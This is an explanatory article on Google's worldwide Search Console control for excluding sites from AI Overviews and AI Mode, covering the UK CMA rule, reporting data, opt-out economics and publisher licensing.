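The setting appeared in some accounts outside the UK before Google announced a wider release. In July Jamie Indigo, who directs technical search work at the US company Cox Automotive, found it in an American account and posted about it on LinkedIn, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now*. Herdl's *Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond the UK* noted that summer that other site owners in the US and elsewhere had also reported seeing it.

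On 31 August, Google added a note to its help page saying it had "rolled out this control to all websites worldwide". Schwartz (2026) reported the release in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*, after Google had gradually widened access over three months. The CMA had said in June that it expected important parts of the controls to arrive well before its deadline, and the worldwide release came three months before that deadline.

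### Changing the setting

In Search Console, a "property" is a website, or part of one, that somebody has registered after proving that they control it. The setting belongs to a property, and the property's owner can change it.

The *Eastmere Courier*'s editor opens the newspaper's property, goes to Settings and chooses "Search generative AI". She then has up to three options:

- include the site's links and content in the AI features, which is the default;
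- exclude them;
- inherit the choice from a parent property, which is the default for any property that has a parent.

A parent is a larger property that contains a smaller one. The *Courier*'s whole domain is the parent of its news section, for example. If the editor wants to withhold the newspaper's investigations and leave everything else in AI answers, she can register the investigations section as a property of its own and exclude only that. With an invented web address, the settings would look like this:

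```
eastmerecourier.example                                    include
  https://eastmerecourier.example/news/                    inherit (include)
  https://eastmerecourier.example/investigations/          exclude
    https://eastmerecourier.example/investigations/2026/   inherit (exclude)
```

A property that inherits its setting takes it from the closest parent whose owner has made a choice, so the 2026 investigations follow the investigations section rather than the domain. If nobody has made a choice at any level in between, the property follows the domain.

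Different versions of a site's address can count as separate properties. According to Google, a property for an address that starts with "https://www." doesn't include the version without "www" or the older "http" version. An owner who excludes only one version could leave pages at another address available to the AI features. Setting the choice for the whole domain avoids this, because a domain property includes all the versions.

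Inheritance also matters when several people manage parts of a site. A newspaper group's head office might exclude its whole domain while the team that runs its blog sets that section to "include", in which case the team's choice prevails for the blog. In October, Google began showing the owner of the top-level domain a notice on the control's page when this happens, according to *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* (Schwartz, 2026).

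The setting also helps the bloggers Cooper and Arnao had in mind, who can't edit robots.txt, as long as they can register their blogs in Search Console. They should check which setting their blogs have inherited, because Google's examples treat a blog at a subdomain, such as blog.example.com, as a child of the main domain. A platform's choice might therefore apply to its bloggers until they make their own.

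The *Courier* would have more trouble excluding a single article. Suppose its investigation into the bridge repair contract is at /news/bridge-contract, in the same section as the traffic reports. Excluding /news/ would withhold the traffic reports as well. The editor could move the investigation to its own section, or put the old nosnippet tag on the page, which would also remove the extract under its ordinary search link. Otherwise she would have to wait for the page-level control, which Google must offer by 3 March 2027.

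Google says a change "generally takes a few days", and that it will exclude content within one to two days, though some pages will take longer because its systems keep temporary copies. That is usually quicker than nosnippet but still slow for news. If the editor excludes the news section on the morning the council postpones the bridge's reopening, an overview might keep using her story into the next day. New articles in a section she has already excluded should presumably stay out from the start, so the delay matters most to publishers that want to decide story by story.

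### What disappears, and what stays

Google stops showing links to an excluded site in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, and stops giving the site's text to the model to use in an answer or a preview. The site then gets no impressions or visits from those features.

AI answers still appear in search after a site opts out. Google warns site owners that content from other sites will still be available in those answers and "may appear similar to yours".

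The *Courier*'s ordinary listing keeps its headline, link and extract. Its articles can still appear in the ordinary Discover feed, as 9to5Google reported when the test began. Google says it doesn't use the setting "as a ranking or inclusion signal" in other parts of Search. Wilson-Beales (2026) points out in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found* that Google hasn't confirmed whether an excluded newspaper also loses its place in the Top Stories rows inside AI Overviews.

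The setting doesn't cover the Gemini app, because the app isn't part of Search. Google also treats a company's choices in Google Ads and Merchant Center, where shops supply product details, as separate. An online shop that excludes its website may therefore still have products in Google's shopping results.

### Combining it with Google-Extended and nosnippet

The *Courier*'s editor can now keep her ordinary listing and its extract while refusing both AI Overviews and training, for her whole site or for a section. For the investigations section, she would choose "exclude" in Search Console and add two lines to robots.txt:

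```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /investigations/
```

The two settings do different jobs, and neither changes the other.

| What the publisher uses | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Extract in ordinary results | Training of Google's AI models | Grounded answers in the Gemini app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exclude" only | Site is out | Stays | Allowed | Allowed |
| Google-Extended only | Site can appear | Stays | Refused for future models | Site is out |
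| Both | Site is out | Stays | Refused for future models | Site is out |
| nosnippet only | Page's text and links are out | Goes | No stated effect | No stated effect |

The first row could surprise publishers, who could easily assume that a switch labelled "Search generative AI" also covers training. Google explains on the help page that it doesn't.

Google-Extended alone suits a publisher that objects to training and wants links in AI Overviews, but is willing to give up links in the Gemini app.

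The new setting makes nosnippet unnecessary for most publishers that adopted it to keep their content out of AI Overviews. Once Google has excluded their site or section, they can remove the tag and get their extracts back. The tag is still useful for single pages, and for publishers that don't want Google to show an extract anywhere.

### The new reports

Google launched reports on AI features at the same time as the setting. One report covers AI Overviews and AI Mode together in Search, and another covers Discover. At first they counted only impressions, which site owners could break down by page, country and date. The Search report also allowed a breakdown by device type, according to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026).

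Google's chart and its table of pages count impressions differently. Suppose an overview about the bridge links to two *Courier* articles. According to Google's June help page, *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, the chart counts this as one impression because both links belong to the same site. The table counts one for each article, so an editor who adds up the table will get a larger number than the chart shows. Click-through rates differ for the same reason. If the resident clicks one of the two links, the rate for that search is 100% for the site but 50% across the two pages.

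For almost six months publishers couldn't calculate any such rate, because Google didn't show them clicks. In June Google had promised "additional metrics over time". Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* that on 2 November, a month before the UK deadline, Google had nothing to announce on further data.

Google began releasing click data for its AI features in Search on 1 December, two days before the deadline. It announced in a blog post, *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026), that sites "globally" could see clicks and click-through rates for these features, which confirmed that publishers outside the UK would get them too. Because the release was only starting that day, some sites may have had to wait longer.

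Google also added query groups and impression share, two kinds of data the CMA had not required. Query groups sort the searches that led a site to appear in AI answers into topics, so the *Courier* might see that people found it through questions about local transport. Google doesn't list the searches themselves. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports Google's explanation that so many are unique that showing them would conflict with its privacy rules. Impression share is meant to help owners judge how visible their sites are on a topic.

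When it released the new data, Google said that 50% of the sites that appear in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Early checks by outsiders were less encouraging. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports that, in data from ten sites, the click-through rate for AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate for web search. Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, found that Google's claim didn't hold for most of the websites he examined, though he stressed that they weren't a representative sample of the web.

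These findings can all be true. Google's figure gives every site equal weight, so a hobby page with a few daily impressions counts as much as a national newspaper. The figure also means half of the sites do no better in AI features than in Search overall. Google didn't publish the average rate or the number of clicks each kind of site receives, either of which would be more useful to publishers.

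Wilson-Beales also found gaps in what publishers can learn from the reports. Google's help pages don't make clear whether a click on a Top Stories headline inside an overview counts as an AI click. If it does, a newspaper's high click-through rate might come mostly from those headlines rather than from links that support the AI's answer. It is also unclear whether the main Discover totals already include the AI figures, so adding the two could count some visits twice.

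Google hadn't added the AI figures to the Search Console API, which lets other companies' software collect data automatically. A publisher with dozens of sites therefore had to read the reports in Search Console or export them by hand.

### Does Google now meet the UK rule?

Most of the UK duties took effect on 3 December. By then Google had measures in place for each of the main ones, though some were new and outsiders can't easily judge whether they are adequate.

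| What the rule requires | What Google offered by early December | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out from grounding for a directory | The Search Console setting | Whether its list of features stays complete |
| Opt-out from training, including models behind AI answers in Search | Google-Extended | Whether it covers models that also rank pages |
| No penalty for opting out | A statement that the setting isn't a ranking signal | Outsiders can't easily check |
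| Impressions, clicks and click-through rates | All three, in the new reports | Whether every site had clicks by the deadline |
| A way to identify visits from AI features | Advice on identifying Search traffic | Whether it separates AI visits from others |
| Clear information on controls and attribution | An expanded guide and a page on attribution | Whether publishers find it clear enough |
| Opt-out for a single page | Nothing comparable yet | Not due until 3 March 2027 |

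The clearest gap is page-level control, though Google isn't late with it. It is less clear whether Google lets websites identify visits from AI answers. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* that on 2 December Google added what it called "information about identifying Search traffic in your own web analytics" to its guide. If that only helps websites identify visits from Google Search as a whole, it doesn't do what the CMA asked. The *Courier* would know that 40 people had clicked its links in AI answers, but not which of its visitors they were.

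Google and the CMA also describe the features that the setting covers differently. Google said in its July help page that the setting affects "certain" AI features, and that it expected to update the list as Search develops. The UK rule uses a general definition. If Google launched a new feature without promptly adding it to the list, it could still use text from sites that had opted out of every listed feature. That would probably breach the rule for answers shown in the UK, but publishers elsewhere would have no such protection.

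Google tells site owners on its help page to use Google-Extended to limit training of "the models used to generate responses". Its earlier assurance to the CMA included the qualifier "exclusively", which the help page omits. The omission doesn't prove that Google applies the setting to a model with several uses, but it would make a narrower reading harder to defend.

Google has also made its instructions easier to find. In October it added the new setting, beside the older tags, to its general document on controlling what a site shares with Search (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc*). In December it merged its separate page on AI features into its guide to optimising sites for AI search, which includes a section on controls. Site owners who want to opt out now have to look for the instructions in a guide that is mainly about doing well in AI search.

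In its August summary, the CMA invited publishers to write to it about their experience of Google's changes. An editor who finds an excluded article in an AI overview can therefore send the evidence to the CMA.

### Did pressure from Brussels or the US courts matter?

The UK rule requires controls only for AI answers shown to people in the UK, so it doesn't by itself explain why Google released the setting worldwide. Google was also facing a similar complaint in the EU. On 9 December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened a formal investigation into Google's use of online content for AI. The Commission was concerned that publishers could not keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode without losing access to Google Search, and that Google might not be paying them appropriately. The investigation also covered Google's use of YouTube videos.

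Opening an investigation does not mean the Commission has found that a company broke the law, and the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing one. If it finds that a company has abused a dominant position, it can order changes and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

Google can use the worldwide setting to answer one part of the Commission's case, since a publisher in France or Germany can now leave the AI features and stay in the ordinary results. The setting does not address payment or YouTube, and the Commission can still examine the position publishers were in before the summer of 2026.

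In the US, Judge Mehta's decision of September 2025 did not require Google to offer an opt-out. Later that month Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in a federal court in Washington. It argued that Google uses its power in search to make publishers supply articles for AI Overviews. Chegg, an online education company, had brought a similar case in February 2025. Google called Penske's claims meritless.

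These cases are harder to make than the CMA's, because the companies have to prove that Google broke competition law and harmed them. The new setting may weaken any argument that Google is still forcing publishers to take part, but it helps Google less in defending its conduct during the period the lawsuits complained about, when publishers had no such choice.

The timing suggests that the UK mattered most. Google began its test with British sites on the day the CMA imposed the rule. In its announcement, it named the CMA as an example of the regulators it was talking to but didn't mention the Commission or the American lawsuits. But by then it had already decided to release the setting globally, and the European investigation gave it a good reason to do so. A single worldwide setting is probably also simpler to run than one that depends on each searcher's location.

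## Does a site gain by opting out?

A site that opts out on its own will probably lose some visits, because Google can usually write much the same AI Overview from other pages. It is more likely to gain if it has information no other site has, or if so many sites opt out that Google stops showing an overview. In what seems to be the only public measurement, one small site lost about a fifth of its search clicks after opting out.

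### Better off together, worse off alone

This example is hypothetical, but the click rates come from Pew's study of American searchers. Suppose people make 10,000 searches about the Eastmere bridge. When Google shows an overview, they click an ordinary result on 8% of searches and a link inside the overview on 1%. Without an overview, they click an ordinary result on 15%. The *Eastmere Courier* gets a tenth of the ordinary clicks and a quarter of the clicks inside the overview.

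If the *Courier* stays in, it gets 80 visits from ordinary results and 25 from the overview. If it opts out and Google builds the overview from the council's website and a regional news site, it keeps the 80 visits but loses the 25. If so many sites opt out that no overview appears, ordinary clicks rise from 800 to 1,500, and the *Courier* gets 150 of them.

| What the sites do | Visits from ordinary results | Visits from the overview | *Courier*'s total |
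|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 80 | 25 | 105 |
| Only the *Courier* leaves | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Everyone leaves, so no overview appears | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Everyone leaves except the *Courier* | 80 | 100 | 180 |

The last row covers the case where Google can write an overview from the *Courier* alone and people click its links as often as before. The newspaper then does better by staying, whatever the other sites do. It would lose 25 visits by leaving if they stay, and 30 if they leave. Every other site faces a similar choice, so together they are in a prisoner's dilemma. They all stay and share 900 clicks, although they would share 1,500 if they all left.

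The dilemma is milder if Google needs at least two sources for an overview. If the last two sites split the overview's clicks equally, either one would get 130 visits by staying and 150 by leaving. But the sites that left earlier would have lost visits for as long as the overview remained.

Publishers could try to leave as a group, although an agreement between competitors might itself raise competition problems. They would also need the cooperation of sites that have little reason to leave, such as the council, which wants residents to know about the bridge and doesn't mind where they read it. The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results* lists other material Google could fall back on, including Reddit, Wikipedia, forums and pages that rephrase publishers' stories. Much of this material comes from publishers' reporting. For most subjects, then, publishers can't get the 150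 visits.

### When leaving can pay

The *Courier* has more reason to opt out its investigation into the bridge repair contract than its report of the reopening date. If no other site has the story, Google may have no good source for an overview once the newspaper withdraws it. At the same click rates, 10,000 searches about the contract would then bring the *Courier* 150 visits instead of 105. The newspaper could exclude only its investigations section and leave its traffic news in.

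The newspaper gains visits by opting out if the overview disappears on more than about 36% of the 10,000 searches. It would lose 25 visits from overview links and gain 70 if the overview disappeared on every search, so it breaks even at 25/70.

The *Courier* could also gain if the overview remains but no longer has the answer. Someone who wants to know what the contract cost might read the overview, not find the price, then scroll down and see it in the *Courier*'s extract. The newspaper needs 25 visits from such readers, or one searcher in 400, to make up for the visits it lost. That seems achievable for a fact people are looking for. The *Courier* would lose this advantage if another site had copied the price, because Google could then cite the copy.

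Opting out could also put some of the 80 ordinary visits at risk if the newspaper lost its place in the Top Stories rows inside AI Overviews, as Southern reported it might. Among UK results for trending news topics that had an AI Overview, a sizeable minority had these rows inside it, according to July figures from the company NewzDash, which Wilson-Beales cites.

Google can also give each site more reason to stay by improving its links. If people clicked overview links on 2% of searches instead of 1%, the *Courier* would get 130 visits by staying, and it would gain by leaving only if the overview disappeared on more than about 71% of searches. Publishers as a group would still be worse off than if overviews didn't exist, getting 1,000 clicks instead of 1,500.

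Google has made links more prominent in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and says that use of Preferred Sources, which lets people choose publishers they want to see more of, has grown sevenfold this year, Abu-Fadel reported. David Buttle, who founded SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on AI standards, believes Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic that they choose to stay in its AI search features, without offering them anything else in return.

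### Does the power to leave help publishers bargain?

The CMA expects the opt-out to help publishers even if few of them use it. Now that the *Courier* can refuse and still stay in Search, Google has to consider what it would lose if the newspaper left its AI answers. The CMA argues that this gives Google more reason to ensure publishers benefit from the use of their work, whether through payment, more traffic or better credit.

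The theory depends on whether the threat to leave is credible. In the example, if the overview disappears when the *Courier* withdraws its contract investigation, the newspaper gains 45 visits for every 10,000 searches. To keep the article, Google would have to offer something worth at least that much, which is £2.25 at an invented value of 5p a visit. The newspaper could ask for more if the article is worth more to Google.

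The *Courier* has no such leverage with its report of the reopening date. The newspaper would lose 25 visits by withdrawing the report. Google would lose almost nothing, since the council gives the same date, and could reasonably ignore the threat.

The low minimum price also suggests that lost visits alone won't earn a small newspaper a large payment. To get one, a publisher would need either a lot of content that people search for, or content that matters to Google for another reason, such as making its answers on a subject reliable.

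Some respondents to the consultation, including Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen and the UK press regulator Impress, thought that even large publishers would be unable to opt out. According to the CMA, they argued that AI Overviews are so prominent on the results page, and people rely on them so much, that publishers may feel they have no real choice. Carly Steven, who directs ecommerce and commercial editorial at the *Daily Mail*, made a similar point in October about being "on the surfaces where users are", Abu-Fadel reported.

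A publisher might accept a small loss of visits this year but fear that readers will forget its name if it is missing from AI answers for several years, or that competitors will take its place. If Google knows this, the publisher's threat to opt out is weak even where the click figures favour opting out.

The CMA acknowledged the concern in June, particularly given the AI features Google had announced for Search in May, but still expected the rule to reduce the imbalance in bargaining power. That is plausible, because publishers had almost no leverage before. But it is a modest claim, since the rule could improve a publisher's position and still leave it unable to get a reasonable price.

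### The case for making Google pay

According to the CMA's account of their submission, Davies and Cohen think a right to refuse isn't enough, because Google's bargaining power undermined the similar right that the EU's 2019 copyright directive gave press publishers. The UK opt-out closely resembles that right, since both let a publisher refuse and leave it to negotiate a price. A newspaper that depends on Google for readers may decide that it would lose too much by refusing, and then it can't charge Google for permission. The main difference is that the directive also gives publishers a right to ask for money, which the CMA's rule doesn't. If publishers struggled to get fair payment with that right, they may struggle more without it.

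The UK control also has an advantage for publishers, because it leaves their ordinary search listings alone. The European right covered the extracts that bring readers to a newspaper's site, so refusing permission put the ordinary listing at risk. The *Courier* risks 25 visits out of 105 by leaving AI Overviews, but it could lose many more if it lost its extracts, as Google's 2019 experiment suggested. Publishers should therefore find it easier to carry out a threat to leave than they did under the directive.

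Davies and Cohen wanted a mandatory licensing scheme, under which Google would have to pay publishers whether or not they were willing to opt out. The Decoder called for a similar legal obligation, modelled on the European right "but with real teeth". Such a duty would directly address the prisoner's dilemma, because the *Courier* would no longer have to give up visits to get paid.

Setting the price is difficult. Google could pay each time an article supports an AI answer, but it would then owe as much for a date that fifty sites have as for an investigation that only one has. It could instead pay for lost visits, but someone would have to estimate how many clicks each publisher would have had without the AI overview. Google has the best data for that estimate and would benefit from a low one.

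DMG Media and Which? didn't go as far, but they urged the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA promised further measures "if needed", but set no date or threshold. The 2024 Act already allows the CMA to require a firm to trade on fair and reasonable terms, so it could act without new legislation.

In the US, publishers have had less success in court. Judge Mehta dismissed the competition claims that Chegg and Penske Media brought against Google over AI Overviews, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Payment is therefore more likely to come from a regulator or a private deal than from these lawsuits.

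### What is Google paying for?

Google says it is open to paying some websites. In a policy paper on AI governance in the US, it said it was testing "novel ways to partner with websites" whose content helps keep AI answers current and accurate. Brooker (2026), in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*, connected these tests with grounding. In the policy paper, Google also maintained that training on publicly available web pages should remain legal without payment, but that developers should let site owners refuse.

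Google also writes in the paper that controls such as Google-Extended "enable markets to work and allocate value where appropriate". This is close to the CMA's theory that publishers can bargain only if they can refuse. But Google was writing about training, and "where appropriate" is open to wide interpretation. Google's test for partners also favours publishers with fresh or unusual information, as the worked example suggests.

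By October about 400 publishers had joined Google's News AI licensing pilot, according to Google figures that Abu-Fadel reported. The publishers include the *Washington Post*, CNN, Axios and the *Financial Times*. Google is also reportedly testing payments specifically for content in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the terms aren't public.

Four hundred news publishers is a substantial number, but they are a tiny fraction of the sites that supply AI answers. The number is also weak evidence for the CMA's theory, because Google was already running pilot deals in June, when its opt-out was still a test in the UK. Google may have wanted the content anyway, or hoped to discourage regulation. Outsiders don't know the prices, so they can't tell whether publishers that can credibly threaten to leave get more than those that can't.

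The deals may also discourage publishers from opting out. In July Tobitt cited a *New York Post* report that Google had threatened to exclude publishers from the pilot if they left AI Overviews. A publisher in the pilot that opted out would then lose its fee as well as its overview visits. If the *Courier*'s fee were worth 50 visits for every 10,000 searches, it would lose the equivalent of 75 visits by leaving, and would not gain by opting out even if the overview disappeared every time.

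Google can reasonably stop paying for content it can no longer use. But the UK rule bars it from penalising publishers for opting out, and some deals might cover more than AI Overviews. If Google stopped paying a publisher for the use of its articles in the Gemini app because the publisher had left AI Overviews, that would look much more like a penalty. The ban on penalties took effect on 3 December, months after the reported threat, and the CMA may eventually have to decide which payment cuts count as penalties.

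### Who has opted out so far?

There seems to be no public count of the sites that have opted out, or list of the large publishers among them. Available reports suggest many news publishers were still waiting in November. Abu-Fadel quoted Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, which owns the review site Trusted Reviews, as saying, "Everyone is holding off." He said publishers didn't want to switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it brought. Josh Muncke, vice-president of generative AI at The Economist Group, said his team hadn't tested the controls either.

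Dicker expected Google to release its click data shortly before Black Friday, when a site that earns money from product reviews would be reluctant to experiment with opting out. Google began releasing the data on 1 December, four days after Black Friday, so Black Friday is no longer a reason to wait. Publishers that depend on Christmas shopping may still prefer to wait until January.

The European Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out, with answers due on 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). Google announced the worldwide release three days after that deadline. Many European publishers must therefore have answered without having used the control, so their replies will be better evidence of whether they wanted it than of how it affected their traffic.

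### The site that pressed the button

The one measured result comes from Cyrus Shepard, who writes a newsletter about search. *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) describes taking a website out of Google's AI features for 28 days and then putting it back. The site had been getting 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about 10% of its total in Search. AI impressions fell to zero within an hour, much faster than the few days Google says a change can take, and returned almost as quickly when Shepard opted back in. The site still ranked first in the ordinary results for one example search.

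Google wasn't yet reporting AI clicks, so Shepard estimated them by comparing the site's total search clicks in the two periods. He put the click-through rate for AI links at about 0.9%, plausibly between 0.7% and 1.1%, compared with about 0.4% for the site in Search overall. By that estimate, AI features brought about 21% of the site's search clicks.

Shepard also found that ordinary links got around 2.3% more clicks when the site appeared in AI answers, perhaps because people trust a name they see twice. Adding this "halo effect" brought the total loss to 23%. In the worked example, the *Courier* loses 24% of its visits when it alone opts out. The two figures are close partly by luck, since the newspaper's share of overview clicks is invented, but both are for a site that opts out while its competitors stay in.

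Shepard warned against assuming that his figures apply to other sites, and the numbers are small. At 500 to 1,000 impressions a day, a click-through rate of 0.9% means five to nine clicks. The halo effect is less than one click a day, which is very hard to distinguish from chance, although Shepard found it was strongest on the pages that had appeared most often in AI answers. He also compared the site only with itself at another time, so changes in its rankings or in what people searched for could explain part of the difference.

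The site is probably unusual as well. Shepard had worked to get it cited in AI answers, and its AI links did more than twice as well as its links in Search overall. On the ten sites Southern reported on, AI links did less than half as well as web search links. A typical site would probably lose a smaller share of its clicks than Shepard's did.

### What publishers can now measure

Since 1 December, publishers have been able to see how many clicks they get from AI features before deciding whether to opt out. Wilson-Beales calls these clicks "exposed" rather than lost, because some readers who would have used a link in the overview may use the ordinary link instead. The figure also leaves out readers the site might win back, such as the searcher who wants the contract price.

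On the typical site Wilson-Beales examined, AI features brought a noticeable minority of clicks from Search. The same switch also covers AI features in Discover, where they made up a large part of most of the publishers' visibility but a much smaller part of their clicks. A publisher that relies heavily on Discover may therefore lose less by opting out than its impressions suggest. Wilson-Beales suggests the gap could also arise because Google shows AI features for stories that wouldn't have earned many clicks anyway.

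In a statement Schwartz quoted, Google says its AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week". That is a lot of visits for publishers as a group, but the statement doesn't include how many they would have had from the same searches without an overview, which is the comparison that matters in the worked example.

Page-level control, due by March 2027, will allow a much better test than Shepard's. The *Courier* could exclude a random half of its new articles from AI features and compare the total search clicks each half received. Because the split would be random, a busy news week would affect both halves equally. However, Google might replace an excluded article with another from the same newspaper, which would make the halves harder to compare. The test would also measure only the effect of one publisher opting out, because no single publisher can test what would happen if most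 did.

Google's reports to the CMA must include data on the use of each control, which should fill some of the gaps. A simple total could mislead, because a thousand abandoned blogs would count for more than fifty national newspapers. The CMA would learn more from figures broken down by type of publisher and subject, along with the excluded pages' share of search impressions. For example, if most local newspapers in a region had opted out, the CMA could check whether Google still showed overviews for local news there.

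To test its theory about bargaining, the CMA also needs to know how many publishers have licensing deals, what Google pays them and whether the deals stop them from opting out. Google's reports don't have to cover these deals, so the CMA may have to ask for the contracts separately. Most of the sites counted in the first report, due on 3 January 2027, will probably have chosen before they could see how many clicks they were giving up.
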